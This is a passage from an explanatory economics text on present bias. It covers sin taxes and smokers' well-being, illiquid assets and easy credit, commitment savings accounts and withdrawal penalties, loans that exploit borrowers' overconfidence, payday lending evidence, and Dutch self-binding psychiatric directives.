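The case for imposing fixed payments is strongest for borrowers who were certain they would repay and were wrong. A lender can't identify them by asking, because people would soon learn which answer got them the contract they wanted. DiTraglia and colleagues tested whether a rule based on facts that are harder to fake, such as age, education and loan size, could pick out who would benefit. The rule did little better than giving everyone fixed payments. Requiring fixed payments would therefore also affect borrowers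 who had judged their situation correctly.

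## Taxes on tempting goods and the happiness of smokers

On days when a Mexican pawnshop offered only fixed payments, every borrower got them, including the many who would have refused them. A tax on cigarettes, alcohol or sugary drinks similarly applies to everyone who buys the product, whether or not they want help to buy less.

Governments usually justify taxes on tempting goods by externalities, the costs that buyers impose on other people, such as second-hand smoke and public spending on health care. Present bias provides another justification, because it leads people to underweight the costs that their choices impose on their later selves. These underweighted costs are called internalities. If smokers ignore part of the harm they do to themselves, a tax can raise the price to reflect the part they ignore.

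### A tax equal to the neglected harm

Take the treat that does harm worth 8 on the day after someone eats it, and suppose that the pleasure varies from person to person. Someone whose β is 0.5 counts the harm as 4, so she eats the treat whenever the pleasure is above 4. By the long-run criterion, she should eat it only when the pleasure is above 8. The tax that corrects her choice equals the harm she leaves out:

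tax = (1 − β) × harm = 0.5 × 8 = 4

She now weighs the pleasure against 4 for the harm and 4 for the tax, so she buys only when the pleasure is above 8. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2009), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, derive this rule from a β-δ model like the one in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Optimal sin taxes* (2006). To set the tax, a government needs to know the harm and β, but not how much anyone enjoys the treat.

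The formula assumes that paying the tax hurts immediately. In an earlier article, *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005), O'Donoghue and Rabin treat money spent today as a future cost, because it means buying less of other things later. A present-biased buyer then discounts the tax as well as the harm, so the tax has to be larger to have the same effect. Their formula is (1 − β)/β × (harm + price), which gives 8 for a treat that is otherwise free. The harm plus the tax is then 16, and she counts half of it, so she again buys only when the pleasure is above 8. For the same β and harm, the right tax could therefore be 4 or 8, depending on whether people feel the cost of paying it now or later. The examples below use 4.

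### One tax for two kinds of buyer

A buyer with no present bias already counts the full harm of 8. With a tax of 4, she buys only if the pleasure is above 12, so if it is between 8 and 12, the tax makes her give up a treat worth eating. The government can't charge her less because it doesn't know which buyers are biased.

Suppose there are 100 people with a β of 0.5 and 100 with no present bias, and in each group the pleasure people get from a treat is spread evenly between 0 and 20. The table shows the total loss from eating treats people should have refused and refusing treats they should have eaten. It leaves out tax payments, on the assumption that the government returns the money.

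| Tax | Loss to the 100 biased people | Loss to the 100 unbiased people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The best tax is 2, the average of the 4 that one group needs and the 0 that the other needs. A tax of 4, which is ideal for the biased group, is no better overall than no tax. Most of the gain comes from the first step, from 0 to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that a small tax deters unbiased people only if the treat was barely worth eating, so they lose almost nothing. The biased people it deters are those who enjoyed the treat least and were losing most by eating it. In their model, some tax is always better than none if anyone is present-biased. Even a mild bias can justify a noticeable tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that if the harm is twice the price and half of all buyers have a β of 0.9,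 the best tax is about 15% of the price.

In the table, both groups respond equally to the tax. Haavio and Kotakorpi consider the case where the most biased people, who consume the most, also cut back the most when the price rises. The best single tax is then higher than the average neglected harm, because the extra tax helps the most biased people more than it hurts the least biased. If biased people cut back less than others, the best tax is lower than the average neglected harm. Schmacker and Smed (2020), in *Sin Taxes and Self-Control*, note that in theory a sin tax raises welfare if people with low self-control respond to prices at least as much as people with high self-control.

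Returning the tax revenue can leave both groups better off. At a tax of 2, 70 biased and 50 unbiased people still buy the treat, so the government collects 240 and can give each of the 200 people 1.2. The biased group pays 140 and gets back 120, but its better choices are worth 30, so it gains 10. The unbiased group loses 10 through worse choices but gets back 20 more than it pays, so it also gains 10. Anyone who buys the treat with or without the tax still loses, paying 2 and getting back 1.2. If biased people hardly change what they buy, they mostly pay more.

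### How a tax differs from a commitment device

The Philippine smokers' contract reached only the 11% who signed it, while a cigarette tax affects every smoker, including naive people and those who, like John's savers, would choose too small a penalty. A tax also leaves the option open at a higher price, so someone with a good reason to eat the treat can pay 4 for it. But like a ban, a tax provides no evidence that the people it affects want the restriction.

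People can vote for a tax, though. Haavio and Kotakorpi model voters who know their own bias and vote on a tax that starts in the next period, so current cravings don't affect the vote. The voter with the middle level of self-control decides the outcome, and the tax usually ends up too low because that voter ignores how much the most biased people would gain from a higher one. If the product is so harmful that the middle voter never uses it, he prefers the tax that raises the most money from those who do, which is lower than the tax that would make them stop.

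O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose combining a tax with a voluntary choice. The government taxes the treat at 4 or more but sells a one-cent licence that exempts the holder from the tax in future. On Monday, both biased and unbiased people take the long-run view of Tuesday's treat, so they buy a licence only if they expect a pleasure above 8. On Tuesday, the tax stops everyone else from eating the treat, and nobody has to give up a treat worth eating. People who do nothing in advance are restricted under this scheme but stay free when the option is a locked savings account.

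The licence works this well only if people know on Monday how much they will enjoy the treat on Tuesday. A naive person who is unsure buys the licence to keep her options open, expecting to use it sensibly, and then eats too many treats. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that people tend to assume their current mood will last, so they may buy licences on days when they crave the product.

### What a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker

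Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, estimated the harm that smokers do to themselves, counting only early death. Smokers die 6.1 years earlier than nonsmokers on average, and standard estimates of the value of a life imply that an extra year at the end of life is worth about $99,000. The harm comes to $30.45 a pack, roughly 100 times others' estimates of the cost to everyone else. Gruber and Köszegi assumed a β of 0.9 from one month to the next, for which the simple formula would give a tax of about $3 a pack.

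Their own figure is lower because smoking is addictive. Each cigarette makes a smoker want more later, and a smoker who foresees this already smokes a little less today so that she will want fewer tomorrow. Since she does part of the correcting herself, the tax can be smaller. Their estimates range from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how strong the addiction is and how fast it fades. They ruled out the lowest values because smokers in their data adjusted quickly to price changes, and concluded that the tax should be at least about $1 on top of any tax for harm to others. State and federal taxes then averaged 65 cents. For smokers who don't foresee their bias, the tax should be higher.

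Gruber and Köszegi chose the β of 0.9 as a cautious assumption and did not estimate it from smokers' behaviour. Because the harm is so large, small changes in β change the tax a lot. At 0.99, the simple formula gives a tax of only 30 cents. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had argued in 1988 that β could be treated as 1. In their model of "rational addiction", smokers know that cigarettes are harmful and habit-forming but think the pleasure is worth it. A tax can then only make smokers worse off, though it may benefit other people.

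It is hard to tell from how people smoke which view is right. Gruber and Köszegi found that women giving birth smoked less once their state had passed a tax increase, even before it took effect. This shows that smokers look ahead, as Becker and Murphy claimed. But present-biased smokers who look ahead would do the same, and smokers with and without present bias smoke less when the price rises.

### Asking people how happy they are

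Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys that asked 36,421 Americans between 1973 and 1998 and 100,663 Canadians between 1985 and 1998 how happy they were. Over those years, states and provinces raised and lowered their cigarette taxes at different times.

Comparing smokers before and after a tax rise would be misleading, because the tax changes who smokes. If the more cheerful smokers quit, the remaining ones look gloomier even if nobody's mood has changed. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore predicted each person's chance of smoking from characteristics such as age, sex, income and education. They then checked whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to unlikely smokers in the same state. A recession or a popular new governor should affect both groups roughly equally.

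In both the United States and Canada, likely smokers became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, a 10-cent increase cut the share of predicted smokers who called themselves "not too happy" by about 1.6 percentage points relative to others, which is about a tenth of the 15% or so of smokers who gave that answer. In Canada, an increase of 10 Canadian cents cut unhappiness by about half a point. The results held when Gruber and Mullainathan allowed for unemployment and for separate trends in each state. Taxes on beer, petrol and general sales did not have the same effect, so the way governments spent the revenue is unlikely to explain the result.

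The estimated American effect is suspiciously large. It implies that a 50-cent tax would reduce a likely smoker's unhappiness by as much as a move from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Extrapolated further, it implies that a 60% fall in smoking would leave no unhappy smokers. Smokers surely have other reasons to be unhappy, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size.

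Even if smokers are happier after a tax increase, that doesn't settle which model is right. A smoker with no present bias who quits because of a tax goes through withdrawal first and feels better later. Surveys taken over many years will mostly reach her in the later period, so she will look happier even though, by her own judgment, the tax made her worse off overall. Gruber and Mullainathan tried to rule this out with the larger Canadian surveys by comparing changes in taxes with changes in unhappiness from one survey to the next. When taxes rose, unhappiness fell among the people most likely to smoke and barely changed among the least likely. But the surveys were at least a year apart, so withdrawal may have ended before the next one.

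Other objections are that people report less happiness if the interviewer has just asked about their love life, and that their mood on the day affects their answers. Gruber and Mullainathan reply that such noise would matter only if it changed in particular states just when cigarette taxes rose, and only for likely smokers. They add that self-reports correlate reasonably well with how often people smile, their blood pressure and other people's impressions of them.

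A more serious limitation is that the $30.45 consists entirely of the value of years lost at the end of life, and a survey of how people feel now can't measure years that a tax adds decades later. A tax might therefore be worthwhile by the long-run criterion even if it made smokers slightly less happy today. If smokers become happier after a tax, that is good evidence that they are getting something they value besides cheaper cigarettes, but a fall in their happiness is weaker evidence against the tax.

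### Later surveys disagree

Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, used a British survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 1991 and 2008, so they could identify likely smokers partly from each person's smoking history. Between 1993 and 2000, the tax on a pack rose by 64% after inflation, from £2.32 to £3.81. Leicester and Levell found that tax increases modestly raised the well-being of likely smokers relative to other people. Scotland banned smoking in public places more than a year before England did, and they used this gap to test whether the bans affected smokers' well-being, but found no effect.

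In 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, by contrast, higher cigarette prices reduced the life satisfaction of likely smokers. Smoking bans made little difference overall but raised the life satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit. A preliminary American conference paper, *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* (2018), also reports that smokers who faced higher taxes were less satisfied with their lives. Brodeur (2013), in *Smoking, Income and Subjective Well-Being*, studied only bans, in American bars, restaurants and workplaces. He found no sign that they reduced the number of smokers, but smokers who did not quit became more satisfied.

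| Where and when | Effect of higher taxes or prices | Effect of smoking bans |
|---|---|---|
| United States 1973–98, Canada 1985–98 | likely smokers less unhappy | not studied |
| Britain 1991–2008 | likely smokers better off relative to others | none found for smokers |
| 40 European countries and regions 1990–2011 | likely smokers less satisfied | smokers who want to quit more satisfied |
| United States 2005–10 (preliminary) | smokers less satisfied | nonsmokers better off |
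| United States, about 20 years to 2013 | not studied | continuing smokers more satisfied |

The results on taxes may be mixed because the easily persuaded quit as taxes rise, and the remaining smokers mostly just pay more. Gruber and Mullainathan suggest a similar explanation for why each cent of tax had less effect in Canada, where taxes were already higher. But Leicester and Levell still found a benefit in Britain, where taxes were among the highest in Europe. The studies also ask different questions and identify smokers in different ways, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is real.

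Bans may help some smokers whom taxes don't, and two models of temptation suggest why. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a cigarette is just as tempting at a higher price if the smoker can still afford it, so a tax doesn't reduce the effort of resisting. In Bernheim and Rangel's account of addiction, familiar cues set off a craving, and a smoker in that state buys at any price. Gruber and Mullainathan point out that in both models a tax only makes smokers worse off. A ban, however, removes the temptation from pubs, which would help someone trying to quit. The European results on bans fit this explanation, while the British results on taxes fit the β-δ model better. Smokers may well differ in which of these problems they have.

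### The burden on poorer buyers

Poorer people are more likely to smoke, so cigarette taxes take a larger share of their income. This is the most common objection to sin taxes. But if people buy too much because of present bias, the tax can also help poorer buyers. At a tax of 4, a biased buyer whose pleasure is 6 stops buying, pays nothing and avoids a loss of 2. A biased buyer whose pleasure is 13 keeps buying and pays 4 each time. Whether poorer people gain as a group depends on how many of them are like the first buyer and on who gets the revenue.

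Gruber and Köszegi calculated that under a wide range of assumptions cigarette taxes benefit poorer smokers more than richer ones, because poorer smokers cut back more when the price rises. Leicester and Levell, who used education as a rough guide to lifetime income, found no sign that poorer smokers also have worse self-control.

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, worked out how a government that cares about inequality should set such a tax. Greater concern for poorer consumers can justify a higher tax if they respond more to it or make bigger mistakes, even though they pay more of it. Using records of household purchases and a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, the three economists estimated that the best nationwide tax on sugary drinks in the United States would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce,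 or about 12 to 25 cents for a 12-ounce can. A tax in a single city might have to be as much as 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city.

Their estimate covers mistakes about nutrition as well as lapses of self-control, so temptation accounts for only part of it. A buyer who doesn't know how much sugar is in a drink would also benefit from better information, which, unlike a tax, wouldn't raise the price she pays.

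### Tastes that develop

Delmotte and Dold (2021), in *Dynamic preferences and the behavioral case against sin taxes*, object that the argument for internality taxes treats a person's preferences as fixed. They hold that preferences develop over a lifetime, drawing on John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that people form their characters by choosing for themselves. The tax formula assumes that the view a person holds when planning on Monday is their real one and that eating the treat on Tuesday is a lapse, but eating it may be a step towards a different view of what is worth having. The blog Velvet Glove Iron Fist (2021), discussing their article, says more bluntly that paternalists side with the earlier self because it is usually the less hedonistic one.

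The objection is weaker if only the pleasure changes. If she comes to love the treat and values it at 10 instead of 6, she will still buy it at a tax of 4, and the formula implies that she should. The objection is stronger if she changes her mind about the harm. Suppose she decides after some years that a bad Wednesday matters less than she used to think, and now puts the harm at 5. She should eat the treat whenever the pleasure is above 5, but at a tax of 4 she does so only when it is above 6.5. A tax based on her earlier judgement would hold her to a view she has given up. The government also could not easily tell that she had changed her mind, since someone who keeps giving in to temptation buys the same things.

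Gruber and Mullainathan cite American data on high school seniors who smoked. Of those who said they would not be smoking in five years, only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Some may have decided that they liked smoking, but about two thirds of adult smokers in England say they would like to give up, which would be surprising if most had come to approve of the habit. Delmotte and Dold's objection is more persuasive for products such as wine, which many people learn to enjoy and few wish they could stop drinking.

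## Money that is hard to reach and credit that is easy to get

Pensions and houses discourage people from spending their savings, much as a cigarette tax discourages smoking, because an owner who wants the money today has to wait or pay a penalty. Laibson argued in 1997 that such assets act as commitment devices, and he compared them to the goose that laid golden eggs, which rewards only a patient owner. By his count, over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid, meaning slow or expensive to turn into cash. This included $5.5 trillion in pension funds and life insurance and $4.5 trillion in homes.

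People buy houses to live in, and pensions often come with tax advantages, so owning either is weaker evidence of a wish to be bound than opening a locked savings account. The protection against temptation is the same whatever the owner's reason for having the house or pension.

### A house that takes a year to sell

Suppose a woman has 180 to spend over the next two years. This year she only decides where to keep the money, which earns no interest. Assume that a 1% rise in a year's spending is always worth the same to her and that her β is 0.5. She plans to spend 90 in each year because both are still in the future. When next year comes, she will give the following year half weight and want to spend 120, leaving 60.

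If the whole 180 is in a bank account, she will spend 120 next year and 60 the year after. Suppose instead that she puts 90 into a house that takes a year to sell. Next year she can spend only the 90 in the bank, and if she starts selling the house then, the other 90 will arrive the year after, when she had planned to spend it. By the long-run criterion, spending 120 and then 60 is only as good as spending about 85 in each year, so the house leaves her better off by the equivalent of about 10 over the two years.

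Now suppose a bank will lend against the house immediately. She borrows 30, spends 120, and has 60 left after repaying the loan. The house is still slow to sell, but that no longer keeps her from overspending.

She can also lock up only money she already has. If 100 of the 180 is next year's salary, she can put just 80 into the house, and she will spend the whole salary because she would have liked to spend 120. Laibson's model therefore predicts that spending follows income even among wealthy people. In one of his examples, a consumer owns assets worth about three times her yearly income, and a predictable 10% change in income still changes her spending by about 4%. The model also predicts that she will spend all of a bonus of 10 next year, but that a rise of 10 in the value of her house will not change her spending that year. The economist Richard Thaler had attributed such behaviour to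 rules of thumb about different kinds of money, but Laibson's consumer behaves this way without making any mistakes in her calculations.

She might instead promise a friend a large sum if she overspends, much as Rachel did before her run. Laibson notes that American courts generally won't enforce a penalty like this, since the friend loses nothing when she overspends.

### Credit cards and American saving

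Americans gained much easier access to credit in the years before Laibson wrote. In 1970, 16% of families had a credit card that worked at more than one company's shops, and by 1989, 54% did. Cash machines also let cardholders borrow on the spot. Meanwhile, personal saving fell from an average of 7.3% of disposable income in 1946–84 to 5.3% in 1985–94. Laibson suggested that instant credit had weakened the protection that illiquid assets give against overspending, and he calculated how large the effect could be if consumers could borrow immediately against everything they owned.

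| β | Capital as a multiple of yearly output, before instant credit | The same after instant credit | One-off payment that would make up for the change, as a share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 29.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.81 | 69.6% |

The actual American ratio fell from an average of 3.2 in 1946–84 to 2.8 in 1994, about the size of fall the model gives for a β between 0.4 and 0.6. But this is one country over one period, and many other things changed, including a rise in the share of national income that reached consumers as cash.

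The last column measures the loss as the consumer sees it when credit becomes available, rather than by the long-run criterion. She gains from being able to spend more herself but loses because her later selves can too. If β were close enough to zero, the gain would exceed the loss and she would welcome credit. Laibson also left out emergencies, one of the main reasons people want to borrow quickly.

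### How much to lock away when needs are uncertain

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who expects to be tempted but also expects to learn something about her needs that nobody else can check. If a bank could verify a medical bill, she could sign a contract that released money only for medical bills. Because the bank can't, any rule that lets her spend more in an emergency also lets her spend more on a whim.

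In this example, the woman with 180 has a milder present bias, a β of 0.8. θ is how much she needs money next year compared with the year after. It is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and only she will know it. For each level of need, the table compares what she would now like to spend next year with what she will spend if nothing stops her.

| Need next year (θ) | What she now wants to spend | What she will spend if free | What she will spend if she must save at least 80 |
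|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.75 | 77 | 87 | 87 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 108 | 117 | 100 |

The last column follows the best rule, which sets a minimum level of saving and leaves her free to choose any amount above it. Next year she will behave as if her need were 1.25 times as great as it is (1 divided by 0.8). If she wants to spend 100, she may have an ordinary need and a present bias, but 100 is also the amount she would now choose for a need of 1.25. No possible need could justify spending more than 108, so a rule that stops her there does no harm. The best limit is a little stricter, at 100, because the people it affects have needs between 1 and 1.5, and 100 is the right amount for their average need of 1.25.

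Compared with a plan that matched her spending perfectly to her needs, having no rule costs her the equivalent of 1.1 out of the 180. The minimum-saving rule costs her 0.6. Fixing her spending at 90 whatever happens costs her 2.0, so she would do better with no rule than with fixed spending. With a β of 0.5, however, having no rule would cost her about 10, and the best rule would be to fix her spending at 90. Amador and colleagues prove more generally that the stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum saving should be.

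She can impose the rule on herself by putting 80 into an asset that she can't spend until the second year and keeping the rest in the bank. A state pension that requires people to save does much the same. Amador and colleagues suggest their result as a possible justification for such schemes, and they reach similar conclusions for people who resist temptation with effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

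A minimum-saving rule is the best possible rule only if strong needs don't become rare too abruptly as θ rises. If they do, forbidding a middle range of spending amounts can help. People who would have chosen an amount in that range must move to its lower or upper end, and if most of them were near the lower end, more people will increase their saving than reduce it.

Amador and colleagues had also claimed that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving and that, with two levels of need, it never wastes money. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected both results. Sometimes the best arrangement makes people give up some money to be allowed to spend more. That money is wasted, but the loss may deter people with ordinary needs from spending more. Penalties for early withdrawal from a pension work in a similar way.

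### Which penalty attracts savers

Americans who withdraw money from a retirement account before age 59½ pay a 10% penalty, with many exceptions. A higher penalty would discourage withdrawals, but it could also discourage deposits. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, tested the effect on deposits in two online experiments with 1,045 members of a panel of American adults.

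In the first experiment, 495 people divided $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts. The ordinary account paid 22% a year and allowed withdrawals at any time after the first week. The researchers set this rate above typical credit card rates so that people would not immediately withdraw everything to pay off debts. The commitment account restricted withdrawals until a date that each person chose, up to a year ahead. It came in different versions, and each participant saw only one. The table shows the average share that people put in the commitment account.

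| Rule for early withdrawals | Account pays 21% | Account pays 22% | Account pays 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 28% | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | not offered | 45% | about 60% |
| Not allowed | not offered | 56% | about 60% |

When the commitment account paid the same 22% interest as the ordinary account, stricter versions of it attracted more money. People with no present bias, and people who don't foresee theirs, should see a penalty only as a drawback. Some participants may have used the account to please the researchers, but they didn't know that other versions existed, so this wouldn't explain why stricter versions attracted more money. Participants were also unlikely to be hiding money from relatives, who would have had trouble seeing even the ordinary account. The results therefore suggest that some savers foresaw their own present bias and wanted strict limits on withdrawals.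 Banning early withdrawals attracted about as much extra money as paying one more percentage point of interest.

At an interest rate of 23%, the size of the penalty made no difference to deposits. Beshears and colleagues think the higher rate attracted people who did not want to restrict their access to the money. As the penalty rises, these people deposit less, which cancels out the larger deposits of people who want that restriction. American retirement accounts also offer a financial advantage, through taxes, so raising their 10% penalty for early withdrawal might change total deposits very little.

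The second experiment gave 550 people $100 each, and both kinds of account paid 22% interest. Again, the account that banned early withdrawals attracted more money than the one with a 10% penalty (54% versus 46%). When people could use both, they put 34% in the stricter account and 16% in the other.

Another version of the account allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency. In theory this should suit people who want both protection and flexibility, but it attracted only 45%. People could withdraw early by typing a sentence to confirm that they had an emergency, and the website accepted any text. This may have made cheating too easy for people who wanted protection from themselves.

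After people had chosen how to divide their money, a computer put all of it into the ordinary account for about half of them. This group withdrew more over the following months than people who got the division they had asked for, so the commitment accounts reduced withdrawals. But the researchers couldn't see participants' other accounts, and some people may have spent more from those instead. The money was also a small windfall earning unusually high interest, so we can't infer much from the exact percentages about how people would treat their pensions.

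### How much a government should lock away

Savers who don't foresee their present bias won't choose to lock up their money, even if it would help them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues therefore asked in *Optimal Illiquidity* (2023) which accounts a government should require people to have. In their model, people differ in their needs, as in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, and none of them expects to be present-biased. The government can't observe anyone's needs or degree of present bias (β). It sets the penalty for withdrawing before retirement and shares out the proceeds.

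If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of 1 − β comes close to the best possible system. If β is 0.8, a worker counts a dollar in retirement as 80 cents. With a 20% penalty, she gets 80 cents for each dollar she takes out early, so she compares the two correctly. This is the sin tax formula applied to retirement savings.

When β varies, the best single tax on treats is a compromise between what different buyers need. For savings, Beshears and colleagues find that two accounts, one fully open and one fully locked until retirement, work much better than a similar compromise. People with a low β would pay a moderate penalty to withdraw early and still reach old age with very little, so they gain a lot from the locked account. People with a high β would have saved most of that money anyway and lose only slightly. The locked account should be large enough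 that people could live almost as well in retirement as before, even if they spent everything else first.

Adding a third account with a penalty of about 13% makes people slightly better off. They withdraw from it often, and those with a low β pay most of the penalties while everyone shares the proceeds. Existing American accounts also have large withdrawals, with about 40 cents flowing out for every dollar that households under 55 put in. Such outflows from a partially locked account may therefore be acceptable, as long as people also have enough money they can't reach. In the model, the best system has more compulsory saving than the United States currently has.

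The assumption that nobody foresees their present bias is too strong, since the same researchers had found savers who chose the strictest lock. But the conclusion depends on this assumption less than it may seem, because a compulsory account protects people whether or not they would have chosen it. Laibson points out in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) that employers also restrict their workers' choices in this way, for example through mandatory retirement benefits.

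### What free borrowing hides

It is hard to tell from people's spending whether easy credit harms them. In Laibson's economy with instant credit, a consumer with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.98 follows the same spending path as one with no present bias and a δ of about 0.97. Only the first would pay to restrict her future borrowing, but an observer who saw only their bank statements couldn't tell which was which. Beshears and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Peter Maxted that establishes similar equivalences for economies in which nobody ever runs into a borrowing limit.

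Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger, in *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010), measured present bias with choices about real money and matched the results to participants' credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and owed more, even after allowing for income and limits on how much they could borrow. The study does not show whether they would be better off without the card.

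### Loans designed for people who misjudge themselves

Lenders can also take advantage of the gap between what borrowers expect to do and what they do. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a competitive market in which people borrow for something they will enjoy later, such as a house, and repay over two periods. A simplified version shows how a loan can exploit a borrower even though the lender makes no profit.

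Suppose the money is worth its face value to the borrower, and repaying an amount x in one month feels like a loss of x²/100, so large payments hurt disproportionately. Her β is 0.5. If she knows this, her best option is to borrow 100 and commit to repaying 50 in each of the next two months. Each payment feels like a loss of 25, so the loan leaves her 50 better off.

Now suppose she believes her β is 0.6. A lender offers her 150, to be repaid either with 87 next month or with 50 next month and 100 the month after. She expects to choose the single payment, because she predicts that it will feel like about 76 and the slower schedule like 25 + 0.6 × 100 = 85. The loan looks far better than any honest one because she seems to be getting 150 for 87. But her β is actually 0.5, so next month the slower schedule feels like 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 and she chooses it. She repays all 150, at a true cost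 of 125, and ends up only 25 better off.

Competition has not protected her, since the lender already breaks even. She pays late at a high price, and she borrows 50 percent more than she should because the loan looked cheap. She would make the same mistake if she believed her β was 0.51. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a borrower who overestimates her self-control even slightly does much worse than one who is exactly right, whereas underestimating it does her no harm.

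The harm depends on the large penalty for putting off a small part of the debt. In the example, postponing 37 adds 100 to the next bill. Suppose instead that the lender advances 100, asks for 75 next month, and doubles any part that the borrower postpones. She pays 50 and postpones 25, so she pays another 50 the month after. A self-aware borrower would choose the same schedule. Because the price of delay is proportional to the amount postponed, a borrower who slightly misjudged her β would only slightly misjudge what she will pay.

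Many American loans had disproportionate penalties. Subprime mortgages, made to people with poor credit records, often required a very large payment after a short time, and borrowers who refinanced to avoid it owed a fee. Most credit cards charged interest on every purchase if the customer left even a dollar of the bill unpaid. The Federal Reserve restricted the mortgage fees in 2008, and Congress limited some of the credit card charges in 2009. Opponents warned that lenders would offer less credit. Heidhues and Kőszegi agree that credit would fall, but in their model this is an improvement because naive borrowers were borrowing too much. The model leaves out default and barely covers whether borrowers learn from experience, so it can't show how large the improvement was.

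### Whether expensive loans hurt the people who take them

Payday loans are small loans at very high interest that borrowers are supposed to repay on their next payday. Economists who have compared people with and without access to such credit disagree about whether it helps. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman persuaded a South African lender that charged about 200% a year to approve a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Six to twelve months later, these people were more likely to have a job, and less likely to have gone hungry, than applicants whose rejection stood. A loan that keeps someone in work may be worth taking even at a very high interest rate.

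Brian Melzer found the opposite in the United States when he compared low-income households with easier and harder access to payday lenders, including lenders across a state border. Those with easier access had more trouble paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills. In Britain, John Gathergood, Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt compared applicants whose credit scores were just high enough for a payday loan with applicants who just missed the cut-off. The loans brought brief relief, but over the following months borrowers defaulted more and exceeded their overdraft limits more often. These studies cover different loans in different countries, so they could all be right.

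None of those comparisons shows whether borrowers foresaw the consequences of their loans. Hunt Allcott and three other economists studied this among customers of an American payday lender in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020). They asked borrowers to predict whether they would borrow again and offered them a reward for not doing so. According to DiTraglia and colleagues, who compare that experiment with their own, borrowers underestimated their rate of reborrowing by only 4 percentage points, and 3% of the loans ended in default. Borrowers valued the reward as a way to control themselves, although it helped them less than they expected. Using a model based on these results, Allcott and his colleagues concluded that banning payday loans or capping their size more tightly was unlikely to make borrowers better off.

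An earlier American study by Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman found that most payday borrowers eventually defaulted on a loan after paying heavily to renew it, and took this as a sign of partial naivete. The two findings are partly compatible, because someone who renews a loan many times and defaults once adds only one default to a long list of loans. The people in Allcott's experiment had also volunteered, and may have understood themselves better than other borrowers.

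The form of the loan may explain why small errors of self-knowledge do little harm in that experiment but great harm in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. A payday borrower who renews a loan typically pays another fee, so each delay costs about as much as the one before. At the Mexican pawnshops, by contrast, a customer who defaulted once lost her jewellery. The shop earned 43% of the loan when a customer defaulted without paying anything, compared with 22.5% when she repaid in full on the last day.

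## Psychiatric directives that override a later refusal

Some people whose mental illness comes in episodes ask in advance to be treated even if they later refuse, because during an episode they turn down the help they wanted beforehand. To carry out these instructions, a psychiatric team may have to keep a patient in hospital and medicate her while she objects, whereas a bank that holds a locked savings account only has to refuse a withdrawal.

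Suppose a woman has bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and of mania, a state of extreme energy and often elation. In each of her last three manic episodes, she stopped her medication, felt wonderful, spent her savings and refused to see a doctor until she was dangerously ill. Between episodes, she wishes somebody had stepped in earlier. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets her ask for treatment in a future episode even if she refuses it at the time.

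*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, explains that a person who signs a self-binding directive agrees in advance to compulsory admission or treatment, and can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Someone from the treatment team must sign it too. An ordinary psychiatric advance directive also records what a person wants in a crisis, but she can write and sign it alone.

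### The Dutch self-binding statement

The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008. It is one of very few countries with one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The present rules are part of a law on compulsory mental health care that took effect in 2020. The text of that law, with proposed amendments, is on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's site for public consultations.

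Anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably weigh her own interests in psychiatric care can make a self-binding statement. She writes it with the clinician responsible for her care. It must describe the circumstances in which she should get compulsory care to prevent serious harm, the kinds of care allowed, their maximum duration and the conditions for ending them. It also names the relatives to contact and says how long it remains valid. An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has approved, reports on whether she has capacity. Then she, her clinician and the institution's medical director sign the statement, and the director sends a copy to the public prosecutor.

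She can change or withdraw the statement by following the same steps. During a manic episode, the independent doctor would probably find that she lacked capacity, so she could not withdraw it then. On a literal reading, she would also need her clinician and the medical director to sign the withdrawal when she was well, which gives them more say than they need.

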